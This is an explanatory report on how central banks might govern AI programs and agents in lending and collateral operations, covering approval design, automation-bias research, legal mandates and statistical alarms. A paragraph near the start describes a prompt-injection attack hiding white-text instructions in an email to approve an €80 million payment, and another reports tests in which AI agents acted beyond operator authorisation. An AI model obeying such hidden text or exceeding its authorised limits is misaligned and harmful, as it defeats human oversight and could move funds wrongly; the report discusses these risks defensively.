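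Supplier updates are another difficulty. A central bank may test an agent for a year, and the supplier may then replace the underlying model over a weekend. The new model may be better on average but still handle year-end badly. The central bank can insist on a fixed version or run the model on its own computers. If it can't do either, it should make the agent's permission expire when the version changes and return the agent to shadow running. Staff can also run a fixed set of test cases every morning to help catch changes that the supplier does not announce.

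An agent that reads documents can also receive hostile instructions hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. For example, an agent might help staff handle delayed payments and read the messages that banks send about them. A criminal who has broken into one bank's email could add a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to treat an €80 million payment as approved. A person would not see the line, but the agent would process it. An ordinary program that reads only the amount and the account number is not vulnerable to this attack, because it does not interpret text as instructions.

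Official tests in 2026 found that leading AI agents sometimes acted outside what their operators had authorised. The limits on an agent therefore have to work even if it ignores its instructions. To test this, testers can plant several hundred hidden instructions in the agent's inputs, and also run the system with a substitute agent that obeys every one of them. The system would pass if no order outside the limits goes through in either case.

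Limits on orders do not prevent an agent from revealing one bank's balance to another or deleting a file. The BIS group gives the example of an AI tool meant to read documents but accidentally given permission to delete them. An agent that answers questions about delayed payments needs to read the queue, but it does not need to see collateral records, send messages outside the central bank or change anything.

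## Who approves, who watches and who answers

Somebody has to choose the program's cap, renew its permission, release or cancel blocked orders, and explain mistakes to the public. A central bank should not give all these jobs to the department that uses the program, because that department has the most to gain from keeping it running.

### One lending program from proposal to audit

Central banks commonly divide responsibility for managing risk among three lines of defence. The first line is the department that carries out an activity and owns its risks. The second is an independent risk unit, which sets the method for assessing risks and challenges the first line's assessments. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

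Suppose the program that sets the size of the daily lending operation is allowed to lend up to €5 billion without approval, and the desk that runs it wants to raise the cap to €6 billion.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Market operations desk (first line) | Explains why it needs the higher cap, how often the program reached the old one, and what the worst mistake would be |
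| Challenge | Risk unit (second line) | Recalculates the worst mistake with its own data and gives the committee a separate opinion |
| Decision | Policy committee | Decides how far an error may move the overnight rate, and approves or rejects the cap on that basis |
| Installation | IT staff | Change the cap; a colleague who did not write the change checks every server |
| Daily running | Desk | Watches the operations and deals with blocked orders |
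| Monitoring | Risk unit | Compares the program's figures with the reserves banks turned out to need, and reports to the committee |
| Audit | Internal audit (third line) | Picks several past days, tries to reconstruct who approved what, and checks whether the risk unit really challenged the desk |

The policy committee stands outside the three lines. Its members can decide how far an error may move the overnight rate, because that is a policy question and doesn't require reading code. The desk and the risk unit then convert that limit into euros. They should show the committee how they did so, because the right figure depends on how scarce reserves are.

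Three lines provide more protection than one only if they look at different evidence. If each line independently notices a certain fault 80 percent of the time, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If the risk unit and the auditors both work from the desk's monthly report, they miss whatever the desk missed, so all three miss the fault 20 percent of the time. For the lending program, the risk unit could keep the old sizing formula running on data it collects itself.

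### The BIS group's ten actions

The BIS group of risk managers from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States adapted the three lines to AI in its January 2025 report. The report recommends ten actions, and the right-hand column applies each one to the lending program.

| Action | For the lending program |
|---|---|
| 1. Establish an interdisciplinary AI committee | Traders, lawyers, IT and risk staff sit on it, and it is senior enough to refuse the program |
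| 2. Define principles for responsible use | For example, no program runs without a named person who answers for it |
| 3. Establish an AI framework and update existing guidance | The bank's rules for approving models now cover this one too |
| 4. Keep an inventory of AI tools | It lists the program, its version and its owner |
| 5. Map tools and stakeholders | The map shows who supplies the tax forecast and which banks borrow |
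| 6. Assess risks and controls in detail | The desk does this before testing begins, with legal and security staff |
| 7. Monitor regularly | The risk unit watches for changes in the data and in the program's accuracy |
| 8. Report anomalies and incidents | A reversed sign goes to the AI committee even if a limit stopped the order |
| 9. Develop staff skills | Traders learn in which conditions the forecast tends to fail |
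| 10. Review and adapt the framework | The bank revises its rules as the technology and its own incidents require |

The group did not identify any entirely new way of managing AI risks and advises central banks to adapt their existing controls. This advice is convincing for software that produces a forecast or a document. Central banks already validate models, control access to data, vet suppliers and plan for outages, and a separate set of rules for AI would duplicate much of that work. Even the inventory would be progress at many central banks. In a policy brief on the Irving Fisher Committee's survey of late 2024, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues describe AI governance as still in an early phase and report that individual departments started most projects on their own.

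The BIS group's advice works less well for software that acts. It tells central banks to treat the output of generative AI as a draft for an expert to review, but an expert can't review a collateral call as a draft once it has gone out. The group's seventh recommended action is for the risk unit to report to a committee. That works for a program that produces a forecast once a quarter, but one that can make a hundred calls in a minute will have finished long before the committee reads the report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points to the same gap in the usual models of human oversight, which were designed for software that gives a person a result.

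A central bank would therefore have to add to the framework. The inventory should list permissions as well as tools, including which accounts a program can debit, up to what amount and until what date. The framework should state who may halt the program and how quickly that person must be reachable. The framework should also involve the policy committee, because the ten actions give that committee no role, and an AI committee of technical experts has no mandate to decide how far the overnight rate may move. The group did advise central banks to start with non-critical processes, and it did not present its framework as permission for automatic lending.

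### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose a program proposes 200 changes to collateral a day, such as calls, releases and swaps, and one employee must approve each. At two minutes per proposal, this takes 6.7 hours, nearly the whole working day. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the employee will receive a wrong one about every five days.

Over 250 business days, the employee reviews 50,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. If the employee catches 60 percent of the errors, the review stops 30 of them and takes about 1,670 hours, or 56 hours per error caught. That time is well spent if a wrong decision would force a bank to sell bonds, but not if most of the errors involve a few thousand euros. Nobody knows the catch rate beforehand, however, and if it is 10 percent, the employee catches only five errors and the approval is mostly a formality.

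### What experiments on automation bias have found

There is some reassuring evidence on automation bias among public officials. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm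 had made them more cautious.

These results compare two sources of advice, so they do not show that people check either one carefully. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, suggests that people miss errors that fit their expectations. The officers used a mock crime prediction system, and trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Central bank staff would probably question a €40 billion operation on a quiet morning, but they might well approve a haircut that is two points too high in a nervous market because they expected a high one.

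Doctors have shown much larger effects. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice.

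Other recent experiments found smaller effects, at least among trained people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. The experiment counted only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. A central bank employee who only reviews proposed collateral calls can also make errors of omission, because the employee never sees a call that the program failed to propose.

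The most relevant experiment on approving an agent's actions used lay people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of the unrequested ones. They had only 18 decisions to make, so fatigue is unlikely to explain all of this.

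Central bank staff should do better than most of these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find the bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. However, 30 percent of the later suggestions in the radiology experiment were wrong, as were 39 percent of the actions in Yan's. An employee who meets one error in 1,000 proposals has much less reason to expect the next one. None of these experiments tested errors that rare, so they may overstate how well a reviewer who approves collateral changes all day would catch mistakes.

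### Making approval work

Some improvements require changing only the approval screen. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied how people review labels suggested by an AI system. The experiment had 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If an employee can approve a collateral call with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the central bank is encouraging approval. Rejecting should take no longer than approving, and the employee can explain the rejection afterwards.

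The screen should also show what will happen if the employee approves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or losing users' files, and weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched approval off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command but not its effect on the files. A useful screen at a central bank would show that the call takes €85 million from a bank with €20 million of spare collateral. Longer explanations of the program's reasoning are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, except when they made checking the answer easy compared with doing the task alone.

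**Reviewing only exceptions** reduces the workload. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity describe approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve everything. Suppose a filter sends the employee 10 of the 200 daily proposals, and over a year the flagged proposals include 40 of the 50 errors. About one flagged proposal in 60 is wrong, and the employee can spend 20 minutes on each and still finish in half the time full review takes. An employee who catches 90 percent of the flagged errors stops 36, compared with 30 under full review. But if the filter flags only 25 of the 50 errors, the same employee stops about 22, fewer than under full review.

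The filter therefore matters as much as the reviewer, and people disagree about what it should flag. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had reviewers label 125 agent actions as risky or safe. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Central banks have an advantage because they can define many exceptions by numbers, such as the size of a call or how much it differs from yesterday's.

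Yan's experiment also shows how exceptions can go wrong. One group wrote rules in advance that allowed a type of action, prohibited it or required the agent to ask. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, yet this group let through about 60 percent of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of the bad actions when the agent asked. A policy committee could make the same mistake by sending every awkward case to the employee on duty, when it should prohibit the actions it already knows it would reject.

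A central bank can plant errors to measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with proposals that look harmless but are materially wrong, and blocking these before they take effect. The central bank has no other good way to count the errors its reviewers miss. If it plants one error each working day, it will have 250 after a year. If reviewers catch 150 of them, their detection rate is 60 percent, give or take about six points. The tests may also keep reviewers alert, as airports hope to do with screeners by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans, but the central bank would need its own figures to know. The risk is that the block fails and a bank receives a false collateral call.

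The same paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. An employee who clears 200 proposals in 40 minutes has spent an average of 12 seconds on each. If approval is a formality, the program in effect acts alone and needs tighter limits.

Asking people for their own estimate before they see the system's advice has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first, but they can still be misled. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed sides in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the advice corrected a mistake, and in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure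 did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the errors larger. An employee can make an estimate first for one lending operation a day, but for 200 collateral changes this is feasible only for a few chosen at random.

On regular manual days, staff do the program's work themselves to preserve the skills they need when it stops. No published study seems to have tested this practice at a central bank. The nearest evidence comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their hand-flying largely intact, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and decide what to do next. By analogy, traders would still know how to enter an order after a year of automation but might be slower to judge how large it should be. If four traders took turns on one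 manual day a month, each would size an operation only three times a year. At least one of those days should be a tax date, with the program calculating in the background so that staff can compare the results.

### Whether the law lets software decide

A program cannot hold a legal power, so whatever it does counts as an act of the central bank. The statutes of the ECB, the Fed and the Bank of England predate the question of automated decisions, and no court seems to have ruled on it. But the statutes give some guidance, because they specify who may decide.

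Under Article 12.1 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks, the ECB's Governing Council formulates monetary policy and sets the guidelines, and its Executive Board implements them. The Council may also delegate certain powers to the Board. The Board can presumably use software to calculate an allotment under those guidelines. Letting a learned model change haircuts in ways the guidelines did not foresee would involve discretion that the Council had not delegated to anyone. In its 1958 Meroni judgments, the EU's Court of Justice similarly allowed clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion, to be delegated to outside bodies. This may matter if a supplier controls the model.

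American law is more explicit about who can receive delegated powers. Section 11(k) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Board of Governors delegate functions to its members, its employees, administrative law judges and the Reserve Banks, but not functions that mainly concern monetary and credit policy. Section 12A allows the Reserve Banks to conduct open market operations only as the FOMC directs. A program at the New York Fed that follows a written directive carries out the committee's decision. If the program set its own objective, it would be hard to say who had directed the operation.

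The Bank of England Act 1998 makes the Monetary Policy Committee responsible for formulating policy, which leaves the Bank more discretion over how it runs its operations.

Banks that lose money because of a central bank's faulty program may struggle to recover it. Under the Banking Act 2009, the Bank of England is immune from damages when it acts as a monetary authority, unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. Article 340 of the EU treaty requires the ECB to compensate for damage it causes, but the courts apply this only to a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an honest forecasting error would probably fall short. The Reserve Bank of India disclaims responsibility in the terms for its sweep. Central banks therefore answer for such errors mainly to parliaments and the public.

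### Which AI rules apply

The EU's AI Act covers the ECB when it develops or uses AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also enforces the AI Act against them. It can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for most other breaches.

The Act's strictest duties, however, will rarely apply to operational decisions. They cover listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and judging a person's creditworthiness. The list does not include lending to a bank or setting a haircut. Rules that people wrote in full, such as a sizing formula, generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The BIS group gave August 2026 as the date for full application, but the EU has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital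 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The ECB could still adopt the Act's standard voluntarily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* highlights Article 14(4)(b), which requires people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on its output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, and planting errors in the system's output would test it better than requiring a training certificate.

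Data protection law applies more directly, but only to information about people. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect an individual. That excludes decisions that affect only banks, but a payment filter that reads customers' names processes personal data and might hold up someone's house purchase. The EDPS would supervise such a filter in the ECB's own systems. National central banks, which carry out most of the euro area's operations, answer to their national data protection authorities, so the same model could have different supervisors at the ECB and the Bank of Spain.

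A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects and have people oversee it. Its definition of an agency includes the Fed's Board of Governors. The New York Fed, which trades for the Fed, is chartered separately, so it is less clear that the memorandum covers its trading desk. Britain has no general AI law. The Bank of England wrote its detailed expectations on model risk, SS1/23, for commercial banks, but it could hold its own models to the same standard. A central bank can also set itself stricter rules than any legislature has, as the National Bank of Serbia did with its internal ban.

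### What parliament and the public should learn

Central banks must report on their policy and transactions, but they don't have to identify which decisions software made, such as the amount of a transaction. The ECB reports at least quarterly and sends an annual report to the European Parliament, where its president answers questions. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and the Fed publishes the counterparties, amounts and prices of its open market operations after about two years.

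Outside auditors have limited access too. The European Court of Auditors may examine only the operational efficiency of the ECB's management. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, is barred by law from auditing monetary policy decisions, but since 2010 it has been allowed to audit the operational integrity and internal controls of open market transactions. That wording seems broad enough to let the office inspect a lending program without judging the policy behind it.

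Any such inspection depends on records. Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that a central bank should be able to reconstruct what a system produced, who reviewed it, which limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. For one morning's lending, the record might show that the program proposed €4.6 billion, a trader noticed it had missed a regional holiday and reduced the figure to €4.2 billion, and the head of the desk signed. An auditor can't tell from the signature alone whether anyone checked the program's figure.

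A central bank could publish which decisions software makes, how much authority the software has, which official is responsible for it, and how often people overruled or halted it. Mustacchi does not ask central banks to publish every model, and publishing those used in operations would be unwise because traders could exploit the details. The bank could show the exact thresholds privately to auditors or a parliamentary committee. If an error reaches the market, the bank needs to disclose it promptly rather than wait for the annual report, because investors may mistake it for a policy signal within hours.

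## Detecting unintended effects on markets and policy

A central bank can find some of a program's errors, such as a duplicated order, in its own records, but other effects show up only in how banks and traders behave. A lending program might size every operation as its designers intended and still lead banks to hold back payments or stop lending to one another. The central bank should choose what to measure before the program starts, because it will need figures from earlier months for comparison.

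### What to measure

The table lists seven effects to look for. Each indicator can also move for reasons unrelated to the program, and the last column gives one such reason for each.

| Unintended effect | Indicator | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The overnight rate drifts from its target | Daily gap between the rate and the target, and the highest rates that individual banks pay | Tax payments |
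| A few banks take most of an auction | Share of the loans won by the three largest borrowers, and the number of bidders | One large bank has a temporary need |
| Payments settle later | Time of day by which half the value has settled | Reserves have become scarcer |
| Prices move before a predictable trade | Price change in the hour before the trade, compared with the same hour on other days | News that usually comes out at that hour |
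| Banks avoid a facility | How far market rates rise above the facility's rate before banks use it | Banks lack suitable collateral |
| Private lending between banks dries up | Volume of overnight loans, and the number of lenders | Borrowing has become less profitable |
| Investors see a policy signal in an operation | Change in expected policy rates in the half hour after the announcement | Economic data published the same morning |

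The United States had two of these symptoms in late 2025, with no new program to explain them. Between September and December, the federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the Fed targets) rose from 7 basis points below the interest the Fed pays on reserves to 1 basis point below. It stayed inside the target range, so an alarm set at the edge of the range would have missed the drift. Daily lending in this market also fell, from about $110 billion to about $90 billion. *Open Market Operations During 2025*, by Cabanilla, Amaya and colleagues, gives a more harmless explanation for this fall than private lenders pulling back. Foreign banks do 80 to 90 percent of the borrowing, and many of them borrow only to leave the money at the Fed and earn the difference. On $1 billion overnight, a gap of 7 basis points earns about $1,900 and a gap of 1 earns about $280, so some of them borrowed less.

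Low use of a facility is a warning sign only if banks would have saved money by using it. The Fed therefore surveys banks and dealers about its standing repo operations, which lend against securities twice a day. It asks how far market rates must rise above the rate on these operations before the firms would actively consider borrowing. In the March 2026 survey, the median dealer answered around 10 basis points, and banks gave much lower figures than a year earlier, according to Perli. If market rates stayed 30 basis points above the facility's rate and hardly anyone borrowed, the central bank would know that something was keeping banks from using it.

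Late payments may be an early sign of trouble. Money and Banking describes economist Darrell Duffie's argument that American banks now hold as many reserves as they do mainly because of the needs of the payment system. If so, a bank running short of reserves would delay payments before it bid up the overnight rate. Perli reports that in late 2025, the share of payments that banks made late in the day approached its early 2019 level. The American money market seized up about half a year after the 2019 reading.

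Traders who anticipate a program's orders are harder to detect. Suppose a program buys €500 million of bonds at 11:00 every day, and the price rises by an average of 0.02 percent in the hour before. The central bank pays an extra €100,000 per purchase, or €25 million over 250 business days. If the price typically moves by 0.1 percent in an hour, the central bank needs about 200 days with a purchase and 200 without to be reasonably sure that the rise is not due to chance. A program that buys every day provides no days for comparison, so it would have to skip some days or vary the hour.

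### How sensitive to make an alarm

Suppose the overnight rate is normally 2 basis points above its target, with a standard deviation of 1 basis point. The simplest alarm goes off when the gap exceeds 5 basis points, three standard deviations above normal. If the readings follow a normal distribution, this happens on 0.135 percent of ordinary days, or about once every 741 business days. A central bank can easily tolerate one false alarm every three years.

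But if a fault in the program permanently raises the average gap from 2 to 3, a gap of 5 is still two standard deviations above the new average, and the chance of exceeding it is only 2.3 percent a day. The alarm would take about 44 business days on average to go off, so the fault would go unnoticed for about two months.

A cumulative-sum test is faster because it adds up small deviations. Each day it takes the previous total, adds the day's gap and subtracts 2.5, which is halfway between the normal average and the shifted one. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero:

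new total = max(0, old total + gap − 2.5).

On ordinary days the total loses half a point on average, so it stays near zero. After the shift it gains half a point a day. Here is one possible run of eight days after the shift, with the alarm set at a total of 4.8:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

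No single gap comes near 5, but the total passes 4.8 on the eighth day. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, let *b* be the alarm level plus 1.166, which is about 5.97 here. The test then gives a false alarm about every 2(*e*^*b* − *b* − 1) days and detects the shift after about 2(*b* − 1 + *e*^−*b*) days.

| | Alarm when the gap exceeds 5 | Alarm when the total exceeds 4.8 |
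|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 741 days | About 766 days |
| Average delay after a lasting rise of 1 | 44 days | About 10 days |
| Average delay after a sudden rise of 4 | 1.2 days | About 2 days |

The simple alarm is still slightly better at catching sudden jumps, so it makes sense to run both.

More indicators produce more false alarms. A central bank that watches 20 independent indicators with the simple alarm gets 20 × 250 × 0.00135, or about seven, false alarms a year. Running both tests on each indicator would give about 13. To get only one a year with the simple alarm alone, the bank would have to raise the level from 5 to about 5.5, which would increase the average delay in noticing a lasting rise of 1 from 44 days to 180. With the cumulative sum alone, it would have to raise the level from 4.8 to about 6.7, which would increase the delay only from 10 days to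 14.

These figures hold if the central bank knows the normal average and standard deviation exactly, looks for changes in one direction only, and has daily readings that are independent of each other. The last condition matters most. If half of each day's deviation carried over to the next, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm roughly every month or two. The central bank can estimate the carry-over from past data and subtract it first. It should also calculate separate norms for tax dates and ends of quarters, when the rate tends to move anyway.

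Another mistake is to update the norm automatically. If the central bank recalculates it every month from the last 60 days, a slow drift becomes part of the norm and never triggers an alarm. The norm should come from the period before the program started, and a person should have to approve any change to it.

Real indicators are rarely independent either. Perli used to summarise the Fed's view of reserves in a chart of five indicators. In late 2025, three showed tightening, including the share of repo loans at rates above the interest rate on reserves. A single cause, such as heavy government borrowing, could have moved all three. The other two, including the estimated slope of reserve demand, still showed no tightening, so a rule that required all five to show it would have missed the change.

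### September 2019

The strain in the American repo market in September 2019 is a good test of such indicators because the pressures were known in advance. On September 16, companies paid their quarterly taxes and investors paid for $54 billion of new long-term government debt. Reserves fell by about $120 billion in two business days, to $1.34 trillion. Anbil, Anderson and Senyuz (2020), in *What Happened in Money Markets in September 2019?*, point out that drops of up to $100 billion in a day or two were not unusual, but none had happened when reserves were so low.

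The average repo rate was 2.43 percent on Monday and 5.25 percent on Tuesday, when some borrowers paid as much as 10 percent. The federal funds rate rose from 2.14 percent on Friday to 2.25 on Monday and 2.30 on Tuesday, just above the top of the Fed's target range. On Tuesday morning the New York Fed offered to lend up to $75 billion. It had to cancel the operation because of technical difficulties and start again 25 minutes later. It then lent $53 billion, and rates fell at once.

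Both alarms described above would probably have gone off after Monday's jump of 11 basis points in the federal funds rate, less than a day before the worst of the strain. An alarm on the volume of lending would have missed the strain. Repo lending rose by $20 billion on Tuesday, to $1.18 trillion, because borrowers renewed their loans at almost any interest rate.

Other signs were clearer, though the Fed needed confidential data to see them. *Recent Money Market Developments* (Anbil, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), a staff memo for the FOMC, compared each bank's reserves with the lowest level it had said it was comfortable holding. Banks near or below that level usually accounted for about 25 percent of the surveyed banks' borrowing in the federal funds market, but for over 50 percent on September 16 and 17. Between September 16 and 18, fifteen banks also paid more for overnight money than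 they would have paid at the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for lending to banks. They avoided the window when they needed it most, partly because banks fear that borrowing there makes them look weak.

### Why the forecasts missed it

Fed staff had expected repo rates to rise by a few basis points, as rates had on the tax dates in April and June. They also thought reserves were plentiful. When they added up what banks said they needed, the total was about $1 trillion at most, well below the $1.34 trillion that banks still held.

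This comparison ignored which banks held the money. According to the staff memo, the eight largest American banks usually had about $200 billion more than their comfortable minimum, while 30 other large domestic banks had only $80 billion between them. For the total to be enough, banks with a surplus would have had to lend it. In a survey that February, banks said they would lend close to $100 billion against safe securities if they earned between 4 and 50 basis points more than the Fed paid them. In September they could have earned about 300 basis points more, but the largest banks did not lend noticeably more.

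The banks may have held back because they were unsure how much cash their customers would withdraw, because the spike looked temporary, or because their internal risk rules limited them. Government money market funds had also cut their repo lending by about $80 billion since mid-August. The market had come to depend on the four largest banks, which were lending about $300 billion net by the end of June, according to BIS's *September stress in dollar repo markets* (2019). *The Market Events of Mid-September 2019* (2021) adds that some large dealers, which borrow cash and lend it to smaller firms, probably faced much higher costs and charged their clients more.

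A program trained on the previous few years would probably have made the same mistake as the staff, because its data would have had no day with both low reserves and a large drain. Its forecast might even have been more confident than theirs, since what happened on the April and June tax dates seemed to show that drains were harmless.

### Estimating how rates respond to reserves

The New York Fed now publishes an estimate of reserve demand elasticity, or how sensitive the federal funds rate is to reserves. The estimate is how many basis points the gap between the federal funds rate and the interest rate on reserves would change if reserves rose by 1 percent of banks' assets, according to MNI's *New NY Fed Indicator Shows Historic Reserve Warning Signals*. A value near zero means reserves are abundant, and a clearly negative one means a loss of reserves would push the federal funds rate up.

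The estimate was −0.04 in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US central bank's reserves still abundant early January, NY Fed says* (2025). A drain of $240 billion, or 1 percent of American banks' roughly $24 trillion in assets, would then have raised the rate by only 0.04 basis points. In September 2019, a drain of about 0.7 percent of banks' assets came with a rise of 16 basis points in two business days, or more than 20 basis points per 1 percent. This crude ratio probably overstates the sensitivity because it includes the spillover from the repo market, but it shows that a low estimate can quickly become outdated when reserves fall.

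The estimate is difficult because rates and reserves affect each other. Suppose banks suddenly want more reserves and the rate rises by 2 basis points. The Fed responds by adding $50 billion, which brings the rate halfway back. A simple before-and-after comparison would show more reserves and a higher rate, as if adding reserves had raised it. The demand curve also moves over time. ECB (2026) research finds that the euro area's curve shifted horizontally around August 2011 and vertically around August 2022, so a single curve fitted to the whole period would describe every part of it poorly.

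The New York Fed's method deals with the first problem by separating changes in reserves from changes in banks' demand for them, and with the second by estimating, each day, only the slope of the curve at its current position. MNI reports that John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, and his co-authors developed the method because interest rate gaps alone do not reliably show when reserves are getting too low. Ungarelli and Kostka (2026) apply the approach to the euro area in *Estimating the time-varying reserve elasticity of money market rates* and find that the sensitivity of rates to reserves there is still negligible.

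The estimate covers only the federal funds market, and strain may appear elsewhere first. On October 31, 2025, the average repo rate was 32 basis points above the interest rate on reserves (Duffie, 2026), while the elasticity estimate still looked benign. A central bank that automates its lending should use the estimate to decide how closely to watch the program, and set separate alarms for the repo market.

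### Telling the program's effect from the market's

Suppose a program takes over sizing lending operations while reserves are scarce, and the average gap between the overnight rate and its target widens from 2 basis points to 3. If the government starts to sell more debt in the same month, either the program or the debt sales could have widened the gap.

The easiest check is to have staff keep recording the amount they would have lent. In the earlier example of scarce reserves, a shortage of €1 billion raised the overnight rate by 40 basis points. If the program has been lending €25 million a day less than staff would have, that alone could explain the extra basis point. If the two amounts are the same on average, the amounts the program lends are probably not the cause. This check requires nothing from banks and sends no signal, but it misses any change in how banks bid once they know that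 lending follows a rule.

To include that change, the central bank could have staff make the decisions on randomly chosen days, without telling banks which days those are. If daily readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 basis point, the central bank would need 16 manual days and 16 automatic days for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 basis point. With a standard deviation of 5 basis points, it would need about 390 of each, which would take more than three years. The method treats all banks alike, since they all face the same operation on the same day. But it requires the central bank to temporarily conceal whether staff or the program is making decisions, so it should announce the trial in advance and publish the list of days afterwards. Banks may also keep habits from automatic days on manual days, which would make the program's effect look smaller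 than it is.

Introducing a program to some banks before others works well when the program deals with banks one at a time. Suppose a central bank wants software to value collateral every minute instead of once a day, and starts with 10 of its 20 banks. Six months later, those banks hold spare collateral worth 14 percent of their loans, up from 10 percent. At the other banks, spare collateral has also risen, from 10 to 12 percent, because markets were unsettled. The best estimate of the program's effect is the difference between the two increases, which is two percentage points.

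This comparison is less fair, because the first group has to keep more collateral idle than its competitors. Investors may also wonder why the central bank chose those banks. The central bank can address both problems by drawing the groups by lot in public, and it can reverse the order for the next program. The method does not work for the overnight rate, which all banks share. It can also hide part of the effect, because if the first group sells bonds to meet collateral calls, the second group's bonds lose value too, and the two groups look more alike.

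A third option is to vary the size of each operation slightly at random. Each morning, the program might randomly add or subtract €25 million, which would move the overnight rate by about 1 basis point either way in the scarce system. The draw is unrelated to taxes or government debt, so a consistent difference between high and low days must come from the operation's size. After 64 days, the central bank would know the 2-basis-point difference to within about half a basis point. It could then judge how much of the wider gap is due to the program's sizing errors.

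The cost to banks is small. A bank that receives €25 million less on a day when the operation is smaller, and borrows that amount overnight at a rate one percentage point higher, pays about €700 extra. The bigger risk is that investors read a smaller operation as a hint about policy, so the central bank should announce the range of sizes beforehand and keep each draw secret until the operation. When reserves are ample, this method does no harm, but it is useless because its effect on interest rates is too small to measure. At the US sensitivity of January 2025, a variation of $10 billion would move the federal funds rate by less than a hundredth of a basis point, and the published rate is rounded to a whole basis point.

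Researchers can sometimes use random variation that nobody arranged. *A Tale of Demand and Supply for Central Bank Reserves* (2026), a Fed working paper, uses unexpected changes in individual banks' deposits, which affect how much a bank needs to borrow but should have little to do with market-wide conditions. It finds that banks with falling reserves become less willing to lend even at higher rates, and that this obstructs the market well before total reserves are scarce. Colombia's intervention threshold happened to allow a similar comparison. Such studies impose no cost on banks, but the central bank must wait for enough suitable events, and the results may arrive long after it needed to decide about the program.

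### What conversations with traders add

Some of the most useful information in September 2019 came from asking lenders directly. On the Tuesday morning, the New York Fed contacted seven Federal Home Loan Banks, part of a group of government-sponsored lenders that supplies over 90 percent of federal funds. According to the staff memo by Anbil and colleagues, the seven reported making only one federal funds loan, of $500 million at 5 percent, before the New York Fed announced its operation, because they were keeping cash ready for their own member banks. Trading data would have shown that there was almost no lending, but not why.

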